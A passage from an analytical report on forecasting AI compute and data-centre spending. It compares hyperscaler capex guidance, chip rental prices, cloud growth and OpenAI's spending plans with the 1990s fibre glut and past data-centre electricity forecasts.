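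Nvidia has committed to buying $203 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in that year, which allows a rough check of its growth forecast. It expects a gross margin of 72 to 73%, so production should cost about 27.5% of sales, and the purchases would support sales of about $740 billion. Its forecast of 75% growth, applied to expected revenue of $400 billion to $440 billion this year, gives $700 billion to $770 billion. The two results agree, but Nvidia chose both its purchases and its forecast, so the purchases are not independent evidence for the forecast.

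Estimating total capital spending from Nvidia's sales requires an assumption about Nvidia's share of that spending. The five largest cloud operators spent 26.8% of their capital expenditure on Nvidia products in the June quarter, down from 33.2% three quarters earlier, according to Chen (2026), in *Chart*. Nvidia sold hyperscalers $60.1 billion of equipment in the quarter to October, which implies that their total capital spending was $181 billion at the 33.2% share or $224 billion at the 26.8% share.

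A forecaster can also start from usage:

chips needed = users × requests per user × tokens per request ÷ tokens each chip can process

All of these numbers can change severalfold in a year. AI agents, for example, may call a model dozens of times to finish one task. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told employees in November 2025 that Google had to double its serving capacity every six months and reach a thousand times the current level in four to five years. He wanted to do this at essentially the same cost and with the same power. Token forecasts are therefore of little use for predicting spending without a forecast of efficiency. If tokens grow tenfold while each chip handles five times as many, a company needs only twice as many chips.

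The last method is to estimate how much revenue would repay the investment. David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia did this in 2024 in *AI's $600B Question*. He started with Nvidia's data-centre sales, which he put at $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled them to cover buildings, power and other equipment, and doubled them again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. The result was $600 billion a year, far more than AI was then bringing in.

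Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or $430 billion annualised. From this, Cahn's method estimates that the industry needs $1.7 trillion in annual revenue. That overstates what it needs today, because servers last several years. Alphabet, for example, spreads their cost over six. If spending has doubled every year and all equipment lasts six years, the annual cost of everything bought so far is about a third of the latest year's spending, and the revenue needed is nearer $570 billion. But if spending stays at its present level, the annual cost will rise to match it over the next six years, and the industry will then need $1.7 trillion a year.

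In 2025 the consultancy Bain made a longer-range version of this calculation, estimating that AI companies would need about $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. Bain assumed capital spending of around $500 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than that in the first nine months of 2026.

Working back from revenue shows how much companies need to sell to justify their spending. It does not predict how much they will spend, and they may keep spending for years before anyone knows whether they will reach those sales.

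### How the 2026 forecasts turned out

| | January guidance | July guidance | October guidance | Spent July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (an estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
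| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

The middle of the October range is about 14% above the January total, so adding up the companies' guidance gave a fairly good forecast that was somewhat too low. Outside analysts did worse. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, they expected capital spending to grow by about 20%, and it grew by more than 50% each time, according to Goldman Sachs in December 2025. The analysts' average forecast for 2026 was $527 billion that month. A few weeks later, the companies' own guidance was more than $100 billion higher.

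The Microsoft figures are not quite comparable. Techzine's *Quarterly results* gave its plan for 2026 as $190 billion in April. By July the figure was $175 billion, but NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reported that Microsoft had not changed its forecast apart from an accounting change. In October Microsoft actually reduced its forecast, by $5 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

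The year's total could still end up above the October range. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Subtracting what Alphabet and Meta had spent, and the $50 billion or more that Microsoft expected to spend in the last quarter, leaves Amazon at most about $43 billion for October to December if it is to finish at $220 billion, compared with the $78.7 billion it spent in the previous quarter. Amazon will exceed $220 billion unless it cuts spending sharply, though the discrepancy may only reflect different definitions. Its guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's count includes equipment acquired through finance leases.

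Spending totals depend on definitions even for a quarter that has ended. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, puts the four companies' third-quarter total at $207 billion, while *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on the German site AktienCheck, puts it at $203 billion. A forecast that misses by 2 or 3% may therefore differ from the reported total only in what it counts as spending.

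Even spending that exactly matched guidance would be weak evidence of demand, because the company would only have carried out its own plan, which was a bet on what customers would want later. Much of the spending is also on things that nobody can use yet. Bug's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW* reports an estimate by Morgan Stanley's analysts that at least half of what Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invest in 2026 will take effect only in 2027 or later, because they are buying land, power equipment and memory in advance. For Google the share is about 10%. Applied to the October guidance, those shares come to at least $285 billion, or nearly 40% of the year's total, for capacity that customers could not use in 2026.

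Spending can also rise without adding any compute if the same chips become more expensive. Nvidia absorbed higher component costs in 2026 to honour existing orders and plans to charge more in its 2028 financial year.

### What forecasters expect for 2027

None of the four companies has given a number for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Outside forecasts range from about $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

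| Forecaster | Companies covered | 2027 capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, in August 2026 | The five largest hyperscalers | About $1.3 trillion |
| Bank of America | Hyperscalers, with no list of names | $1.163 trillion |
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | About $1 trillion |

Kress's figure comes from the AktienCheck article and Bank of America's from the Italian outlet LaC News24. The fifth company in Kress's group is presumably Oracle, but including it explains only a little of the gap. In the June quarter Chen's five companies spent $181.5 billion, while Fitzgerald's growth rates imply about $172 billion for his four. If the proportions stay the same, Kress's forecast comes to roughly $1.23 trillion for the four, still more than $200 billion above Fitzgerald's. Kress has better information about orders than almost anyone, but her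 company would receive much of the money.

Other choices about which companies to include change the total more. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. Adding SpaceX to any row would raise that row's total by more than a fifth.

*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a lower forecast. An analyst at a London research firm expected the four companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would bring in over the same period. If the forecast includes 2026, current guidance and Fitzgerald's estimate imply that the companies will have spent nearly all of the $1.8 trillion by the end of 2027. If it covers only 2027 and 2028, it averages $900 billion a year.

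Forecasts of physical capacity are more useful to a developer than forecasts of spending. Morgan Stanley expects the four companies to add about 20 gigawatts in 2027, with roughly 7 at Google, 5 each at Amazon and Microsoft, and 4 at Meta. The companies will keep some of this capacity for their own products, so not all of it will go to AI developers.

Bloomberg Intelligence's Kunjan Sobhani noted in July that data-centre companies had indicated they might slow spending if necessary. But they have already committed to a lot of this spending. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, including energy and inventory as well as equipment, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Those purchases will be part of later years' spending whether or not customers want the capacity.

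### Rental prices

The price of renting a chip is more independent evidence, because it depends on what customers will pay now. There is no single price. The figures below are all for renting one H100 for an hour.

| Date | What was measured | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid | $1.95 |
| 1 October 2026 | Nebius's list price, on demand | $4.50 |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Median of 36 advertised on-demand rates | $3.53 |
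| 16 October 2026 | Index of completed rentals from neoclouds | $2.74 |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied rental price | $2.95 |

The two mid-October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The completed-rentals index gives more weight to large deals, while the other figure is the middle of a list of advertised prices. The November figure, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), uses a third measure. So the table doesn't show that rents rose by 21 cents between October and November, or that they fell from Nebius's $4.50.

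Changes within one series are more reliable. During 2026, rents rose 35% for H100s, 120% for B200s and 160% for H200s. These figures come from Ornn data published by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than in January. Across all the chip models, rents were 9 to 143% above what they would have been if chips lost a sixth of their original value each year. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, but the other rental figures for 2026 also show increases.

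Rising rents on old chips are evidence against a current surplus of compute, but weaker evidence about 2027, when far more capacity will arrive. The rents may partly reflect a shortage of memory. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and it rented for $6.88 in late November, more than twice the H100's price. The market is also thin enough for prices to swing sharply. The H200's price had risen 14.7% in a single week, while the price of the B300, the newest chip in the group, fell 5.7%.

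### Cloud sales and tokens

Cloud revenue shows what customers have paid for, and its growth has sped up.

| Growth from a year earlier | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 63% | More than 100% |
| Microsoft Azure | 40% | 48% |
| Amazon Web Services | 28% | 39% |

The first column is from Techzine. The second takes Amazon's figure from Finance.ua and the rest from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Cloud divisions were still spending heavily to achieve that growth. Amazon Web Services took in $46 billion in the third quarter and had capital expenditure of $51 billion.

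Google's figure includes sales of complete TPU systems to outside customers, which Google Cloud began to count in the second quarter, EconoTimes reports. Selling a machine brings in more revenue at once than renting it out. A more general problem is that AI developers are among the cloud companies' largest customers, and they pay partly with money from investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. Google and Microsoft, for instance, were both anchor investors in Anthropic's stock-market listing. A cloud bill paid from a funding round is real revenue for the cloud company, but it doesn't yet show that the developer can cover the bill from sales.

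Token counts are a more direct measure of use. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), covering a talk by Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia, reported a rise from about 6 million tokens a minute in October 2025 to roughly 15 billion by March 2026, which would be a 2,500-fold increase.

Omdia's starting value of 6 million tokens a minute is almost certainly a thousand times too low. It amounts to 8.6 billion tokens a day, or about one for every person on Earth. Altman said at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025 that the company's API was processing more than 6 billion tokens a minute. If Omdia's numbers are for the API, as seems likely, usage grew 2.5-fold in five months. At that pace it would grow ninefold in a year, which is still very fast but far more believable than the growth implied by the original starting value.

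Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand because tokens vary widely in cost and value. A large model solving a hard problem uses far more computing power per token than a small one labelling emails. A developer can also raise its token count by making its models generate more reasoning before they answer, whether or not customers would pay extra for the results.

### Cash flow and the market's reaction in October

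Free cash flow indicates how long Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can keep spending without outside money. The four had a combined $62 billion of it in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft had cash left over, at $18.6 billion. The quarter was Meta's first with negative free cash flow since it listed in 2012.

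Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to be about minus $163 billion in 2027. The companies have begun to borrow to cover the shortfall. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among lenders.

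The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. Alphabet fell by almost 13%, or about $500 billion, on the worst trading day in its history. Amazon fell about 7%. Microsoft, which beat expectations, rose about 4% in after-hours trading.

The results disappointed in the older businesses that pay for the data centres, and were not clear evidence of weak AI demand. Alphabet's cloud sales had just doubled, but its search revenue grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and investors worried that AI answers were replacing profitable search advertising. Amazon's revenue and earnings also missed expectations, and its forecast for the holiday quarter was weak. These results still matter for compute, because a company with slower-growing profits has less to spend on chips and must persuade lenders to provide more.

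Investors had been less worried about the size of the spending in July. Microsoft's market value rose by $450 billion in a day, the largest one-day increase for any company, after it reported its fastest cloud growth in four years. Amazon raised its capex forecast, but shareholders still welcomed its results, which showed cloud growth speeding up for the fifth quarter in a row. But Meta's shares fell nearly 8% and Alphabet's fell 7%, because shareholders could not see a clear return.

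### Altman's warning about double counting

At an event in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, Sam Altman said that many chipmakers expected to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. He said they were all talking to the same silicon supply chain, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips" (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*).

格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese account of the same remarks, includes Altman's explanation of why chipmakers are overestimating OpenAI's demand. For a long time the industry had essentially one supplier of AI chips, so anyone planning factory capacity could ask companies like OpenAI how much they expected to need and get a reasonable idea of the market. With several suppliers, each can get an encouraging answer from the same customer, and adding up their plans counts that customer more than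 once.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic will need 100 units of chips next year. Chipmaker A expects to sell them 70, B expects 40 and C expects 30. Each forecast is plausible alone, but they add up to 140. All three chipmakers reserve wafers and memory to match their forecasts, so their suppliers plan for 40% more than the two developers will use.

Now say the developers have signed for 90 units: 60 from A, 20 from B and 10 from C. The chipmakers hope to sell another 50, but the developers need only 10 more. The other 40 will go unsold, and B and C, the newer suppliers, will probably be left with most of them. If the developers had signed for all 140, the chipmakers would be safe as long as the developers could pay, but the developers would have 40 idle units.

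Suppliers say their orders are firm and they cannot make enough. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, has said that demand exceeds supply. The memory maker Micron had commitments for more than 75% of its shipments for the 2027 financial year and could not see when supply would catch up. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, had sold nearly all its 2027 output and was taking orders for 2028. The day after Altman spoke, Kress said that demand for Nvidia's products still exceeded supply.

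These statements count against the claim that chips will sit unsold now, but Altman was mainly concerned about timing. He thought demand for data centres was solid and said at the same event that "the industry will be fine". EconoTimes' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Cites AI Demand as Nvidia Prepares Results* (2026) notes that he gave no figures. A shortage hides double counting. If the factories in the example could make only 80 units, all three chipmakers would sell everything and the inflated forecasts would do no harm. The error would appear once the factories could make 140.

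Full order books further up the supply chain don't rule out double-counted demand. Micron sells memory to chipmakers, whose orders depend on what they expect to sell to AI developers. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and the latest increase was mainly for memory. Micron can therefore have a binding contract with a chipmaker that is counting on the same OpenAI order as its rivals.

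Altman has an interest too, since a buyer that tells its suppliers they have competition may get a better price. OpenAI's projections of its needs have also changed more than once. Still, Altman's description fits what the suppliers have disclosed. In August, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI had committed to large deployments of Nvidia equipment through 2030, which comes to about 12 gigawatts. AMD is supplying both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear from the public figures how much the suppliers' plans overlap.

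Nvidia has taken on some of the risk directly. It expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that it supports with its own balance sheet. It has also given $105 billion of credit support to a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. If OpenAI needed less compute than expected and could not pay its rent, Nvidia could lose chip sales and also have to honour the guarantee.

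## Earlier infrastructure forecasts: fibre-optic networks and data-centre electricity

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid millions of miles of fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that had not yet arrived. Traffic grew quickly, but much more slowly than they had planned for, and most long-distance data carriers went bankrupt. Electricity forecasters have also had to guess how fast computing would grow. Some prominent forecasts from 1999 and 2007 were far too high, while some later ones were too low.

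### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In a mailing-list post, *off-topic* (2010), Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied network traffic at AT&T, traced the department's claim to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNET. UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks and belonged to the telecommunications company WorldCom. Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002) reported that the Federal Communications Commission repeated the claim in its reports with no other source.

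People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that the company routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone and said the figure had referred to capacity, which it was expanding to meet many orders from internet providers. By the end of 2000, O'Dell was giving separate growth rates for the two, saying that traffic doubled each year and capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, the share of the network in use would fall by three-quarters every year.

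The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the general public online and traffic doubled every three or four months. Odlyzko estimated in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main long-distance links in the United States roughly doubled each year after that, by which he meant it grew 70 to 150%. His evidence was partly circumstantial because most providers kept their figures secret.

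A simple calculation contradicts the popular claim that traffic was doubling every three months. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months would have multiplied that by 17 million in six years. Even with 500 million users worldwide, each would have needed to send or receive 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

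Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 2,000 in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows by a factor of 8. A company that built for the faster rate would have had about 250 times as much capacity as it needed if traffic grew at the slower one.

Many engineers knew that the claim of tenfold annual growth in internet traffic was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed at the time. According to his summary of their replies, veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was wrong, because they could see how much traffic they exchanged with UUNET and suppliers told them about equipment deliveries. They rarely said so in public, partly out of loyalty and partly because the claim helped them win budgets. AT&T managers were repeating it to customers, even though the company's own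 researchers had found that internet traffic only doubled each year. When Odlyzko corrected the managers at the end of 2000, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the correction meant that the company was gaining market share, but the belief that it was falling behind had been a good argument for more money.

Global Crossing, which laid an early transatlantic cable independent of the established telephone companies, failed despite a sensible demand forecast. Odlyzko's later post, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023), explains that the company's business plan assumed demand would double each year and competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. But competitors, encouraged by the faster growth rate, obtained all three, and the extra supply helped ruin Global Crossing. AI developers run the same risk if they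 all build for the same customers.

### What happened to the unused fibre

In 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, according to the research firm TeleGeography. The price of sending data had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, to about 12% of the starting price. The fall in prices is better evidence of a glut than the share of fibre in use. The 2.7% figure exaggerates how much money the companies wasted, because digging the trench is expensive and adding spare strands is cheap. Carriers often buried four conduits and put fibre in only one, keeping the others for later.

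Level 3, a network company whose shares had lost more than 95% of their value, raised $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals. In 2006, Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* reported that companies were using more and more of this idle ("dark") fibre after buying it for a fraction of what it had cost to lay. It also reported that Level 3 had just bought the fibre of another company, ICG.

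Universities also benefited. In early 2003 FiberCo, an organisation working for American research networks, acquired more than 2,500 route-miles of fibre from Level 3, according to Corbato and Cotter (2005). FiberCo passed it on to regional university networks, which ran their own equipment on it.

Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried traffic because better fibre came on the market first. In some cases, carriers pulled the newer fibre through the empty conduits instead. He based this on conversations with people in the industry and asked for firmer data. Dark fibre is now valuable again. In July 2026, Verizon signed a deal to supply it to Google for more than $1 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon's $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*.

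### Electricity forecasts that were too high

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills warned in Forbes magazine that the internet would require much more coal-fired electricity. In an article reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), they estimated that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move 2 megabytes of data. According to RMI's summary of the exchanges, they claimed that the internet used 8% of American electricity in 1998 and would use half by 2008. They had prepared the underlying paper for a group funded by a coal industry association.

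Mills had estimated that the internet used 295 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year (one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours). Jonathan Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research centre, checked the calculation item by item. They reported in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999) that the estimate was about eight times too high. The largest items were as follows.

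| Equipment | Mills, TWh | Koomey and colleagues, TWh | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each with cooling, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | One server hosts several sites and draws 0.3 kilowatts, not 1.5 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 0.2 kilowatts for an ordinary PC, not 1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Used a phone company's figure for electricity per minute of calls |
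| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | 0.2 kilowatts, not 1, and fewer hours online |

Some of the corrections erred in Mills's favour. The memo used a figure of 200 watts for a typical PC and monitor, but Berkeley Lab (2001) reported measurements of 135 watts.

The memo did not address Mills's growth forecast, but the lower starting point makes that forecast far less plausible. If the internet's share of electricity use was about 1% rather than 8%, it would have had to grow fiftyfold in ten years to reach half. National figures were also inconsistent with Mills's claims. As Koomey notes in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again*, American electricity use grew more slowly in 1996–2000 than in the four years before, even though the economy grew faster.

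The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a better starting point in 2007. Its *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* estimated that American data centres had used about 60 TWh in 2006, double the amount five years earlier. It projected that their use would nearly double again by 2011, to about 100 TWh, if current trends continued.

Actual use was about a third lower. Berkeley Lab (2016) estimated it at 70 TWh in 2014, only about 4% more than in 2010, so 2011 use was probably around 68 TWh. Cooling had improved, and servers drew less power when idle. Companies had also learned to run several virtual machines on one server, so one server at 50% load could replace five at 10%.

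Efficiency explains only part of the difference, however. Server shipments fell noticeably in 2009, probably because of the recession, so data centres had less computing to power than the EPA had expected. The EPA had also presented its figure as a projection of current trends. In the same report, it said that the best available practices could cut that figure by up to 55%, to roughly 45 TWh. Actual electricity use fell between the two figures.

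### Growth in computing and growth in electricity

Forecasters often assume that electricity will grow as fast as computing. As with forecasts of chip purchases based on token counts, this leaves out efficiency:

electricity used = amount of computing × electricity per unit of computing

Electricity use per unit of computing usually falls as computing grows. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) measured the world's data-centre computing and electricity use by adding up servers, storage, network equipment and cooling. They counted computing in "compute instances", virtual machines that each run a customer's software. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, reports that instances rose 6.5-fold from 2010 to 2018, while electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. Scaling up the 2010 electricity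 figure in proportion to instances would have given about 1,260 TWh for 2018, roughly six times the measured figure.

Computing grew by about 26% a year while electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year, so total electricity use barely changed. This makes electricity use hard to forecast even when efficiency gains are included. If electricity use per instance had fallen by only 10% a year, total use would have grown by 14% a year and doubled in less than six years.

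Some of the gains from 2010 to 2018 were also hard to repeat. According to Data Center Knowledge, the electricity used by computing equipment rose from 92 to 130 TWh, while everything else, mostly cooling and losses in the power supply, fell from 102 to 75 TWh. Further improvements to cooling and power supply could therefore save at most 75 TWh. Companies had also saved electricity by moving work from their own server rooms to more efficient cloud data centres, but by 2018 cloud data centres already hosted 89% of instances.

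### Forecasts that were too low

Berkeley Lab expected American data centres to use about 73 TWh of electricity in 2020, 4% more than in 2014. Its next major study, published in December 2024, found that they had already used about 76 TWh in 2018 and used 176 TWh in 2023. AI servers with accelerators were a large part of the reason for the increase.

Masanet and colleagues had been more careful, writing that known efficiency improvements could keep data-centre electricity use roughly constant for the next doubling of computing if governments and industry kept pushing for them. At the pace of the 2010s, computing would double in about three years, so their claim extended only to about 2021. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 415 TWh worldwide in 2024, about twice the figure that Masanet's team gave for 2018. The two studies don't count exactly the same facilities,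 but the difference is too large for that to be the main explanation.

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. In 2025 it had projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*. Reaching that from 415 TWh in 2024 requires growth of nearly 15% a year, which would have given 476 TWh in 2025. The growth path implied by the IEA's forecast was therefore only about 2% too low after its first year, a much smaller error than in the studies from before the AI boom.

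| Forecast | Covers | Electricity use | Growth per year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, base case | World | 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 in 2030 | 15% | Forecast equipment sales, efficiency and use |
| Berkeley Lab | United States | 176 TWh in 2023 to 325–580 in 2028 | 13–27% | Equipment shipments, with ranges for chip sales, operation and cooling |
| Chen and colleagues | Six large American companies | 118 TWh in 2024 to 239–295 in 2030 | 12–17% | Assumed rates at which each company adds sites |

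The IEA also extended its base case to 2035 and published three alternatives. In the base case, data centres use about 1,200 TWh that year. If companies adopt AI faster and meet fewer obstacles to building, the figure exceeds 1,700 TWh. If efficiency improves faster, it is about 970 TWh, and if AI adoption is slow and local bottlenecks persist, it is about 700 TWh.

The IEA and Berkeley Lab both multiply the expected number of machines by the power each one draws. This avoids the mistake of scaling electricity with traffic or usage, but they still have to forecast AI chip sales, which depend on uncertain demand. Chen and colleagues assume growth of 15, 25 or 35% in each company's sites and adjust for how much of its work is AI. They describe their results as consistent with the IEA's, but this is weak support because the growth rates were assumed.

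Patel's forecast, which comes from the AI industry, puts the world's AI capacity at about 170 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Running at an average of 70% of full power, that capacity would use about 1,040 TWh a year. AI alone would then use more electricity in 2029 than the IEA's base case has for all data centres in 2030. Either the IEA's base case is much too low or the industry will build much less than Patel expects, so a developer planning for 2029 shouldn't combine his figures for chip supply with the IEA's for power supply.

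### Why requests to connect to the grid overstate demand

Some forecasts start from companies' requests to connect new buildings to the grid. In Texas these requests reached about 474 gigawatts in 2026, mostly for data centres. That is more than five times the 85 gigawatts the state's grid supplied at its peak in August 2023.

The Texas queue is also far more than the chips could use. It is 3.6 times the capacity that all data centres in the United States together would need in 2028 at the top of Berkeley Lab's range, which is about 132 gigawatts even if they ran at only half their capacity on average.

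Most of the difference comes from how the queue works. A grid connection can take years and a request costs little compared with a data centre, so companies have good reason to apply before they have a customer, a loan or any chips. Some applicants never intend to build and hope to sell the site, which is worth much more with a place in the queue. Companies also apply in several places for one project and build wherever they can connect first.

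Suppose an AI developer wants one 500-megawatt campus. Three construction companies compete for the contract, and each applies for a grid connection at two sites. The connection queue grows by 3,000 megawatts, but the campus will only ever draw 500. Altman described the same double counting among chipmakers, but it can go further here, because a chipmaker has to commit real money to reserve factory capacity. A longer queue also gives everyone a reason to apply earlier and more often, which lengthens it further.

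In August 2026, Texas ordered an audit of the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid. The result matters to AI developers because speculative projects delay real ones. A grid operator has to study whether its lines can carry each new load, and the answer depends on which projects ahead of it in the queue get built. If a utility builds power lines for all of them, other customers may have to pay for lines that nobody uses.

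Even a badly inflated queue can contain more real demand than the grid can supply. If only a tenth of the Texas requests were genuine, they would total 47 gigawatts, more than half of the state's 2023 peak demand.

### How well the fibre comparison fits AI

The clearest difference between the fibre glut and AI in late 2026 is that customers are using the AI capacity. Cloud companies say demand exceeds supply, and rental prices for older chips rose during the year. In 2002, almost all the fibre was unused and prices were collapsing.

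The internet had a shortage of capacity before it had a glut. According to engineers who wrote to Odlyzko, traffic growth slowed in 1997 partly because equipment makers could not supply enough capacity. Network companies then expanded their networks very quickly in 1997 and 1998, which made the 100-day claim look more believable. Networks were full in 1996, but that was little help in predicting conditions in 2001.

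A large, sudden increase in capacity is a better test. At the end of 1998, Switzerland's university network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic growth sped up briefly, then returned to its usual rate. From 1996 to early 2001, traffic grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165% a year, so the link ended up about a fifth as full as it had been at the start. If AI demand behaves like this, large new data centres will relieve the shortage without creating much extra use, but if many customers are waiting for chips, they will fill the new capacity at close to current prices. The first big test will come in 2027, when much of the capacity that the largest cloud companies paid for in 2026 comes into service.

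"Fully used" can also mean only that customers have reserved all of a cloud company's chips, whether or not the chips are busy. UUNET's orders from internet providers were real too, but many of those providers were also guessing about future traffic. Some carriers went further and swapped capacity with each other, and both sides recorded the swap as revenue, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. AI suppliers that invest in their own customers raise a similar doubt about demand, though a milder one because the developers do get chips they can use.

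Idle time does not prove too much capacity, either. Odlyzko pointed out that people bought fast computers to get quick responses, even though the machines sat idle more than 99% of the time. A developer serving a chatbot likewise needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day.

Fibre can carry data for decades, but its long life did not protect the companies that laid it. Prices for data transmission fell by about 88% in two years. AI chips would keep about half their value over the same period if they lost 28% a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed. This weakens the common argument that an AI bust would be worse than the fibre bust because chips lose value faster. Odlyzko made a related point about undersea cables, whose owners sold capacity on 25-year contracts. A customer whose traffic doubled every year would need almost ten times as much capacity within about three years, and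 the original link would hardly be worth keeping. He concluded that such a contract was really useful for about three years and that companies should account for it on that basis.

The difference in lifetimes matters more to whoever buys the equipment after a crash. The university networks that got fibre in 2003 could raise its capacity for years by changing the equipment at each end. If the 28% rate held, four-year-old AI chips would be worth about 27% of their original price. They would also be much less efficient than the newest chips. A university that bought them could still do useful research, but matching a frontier developer would take far more chips and electricity. Buildings, land and grid connections would stay useful longer, much as the empty conduits did, but mostly to organisations that could afford new chips.

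Demand would also catch up with a smaller overbuild sooner. Doubling every year, internet traffic would have taken about five years to fill the fibre in place in 2002, even if each strand could carry no more than before. If AI companies built twice the capacity they needed and demand doubled every year, it would catch up in one year. Large cloud companies could probably cover the cost of that year with profits from their other businesses, but a developer or neocloud with monthly rent or debt payments might not be able to.

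## OpenAI: spending plans revised up and down

OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other AI laboratory at the end of 2025, but unlike Google, it has no older business to fund that computing. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, so to keep ordering chips for later years, it has to convince investors and suppliers that its revenue will grow enough to pay for them. OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times since January 2025, and the headline figures are hard to compare.

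### Five spending figures in eighteen months

| Date | Amount | Period | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | Stargate data centres in the United States | Joint investment target |
| Late 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | About eight years | Roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity | Contracts and preliminary deals combined |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | Compute | Target given to investors |
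| July 2026 | About $750 billion | To the end of the decade | Computing that OpenAI has signed up for | Commitments, on mostly unpublished terms |
| July 2026, reported in September | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | Projection in a company presentation |

Stargate is a project of OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX to build data centres for OpenAI. The partners hoped to invest $500 billion together, starting with $100 billion, but OpenAI never agreed to pay that amount itself.

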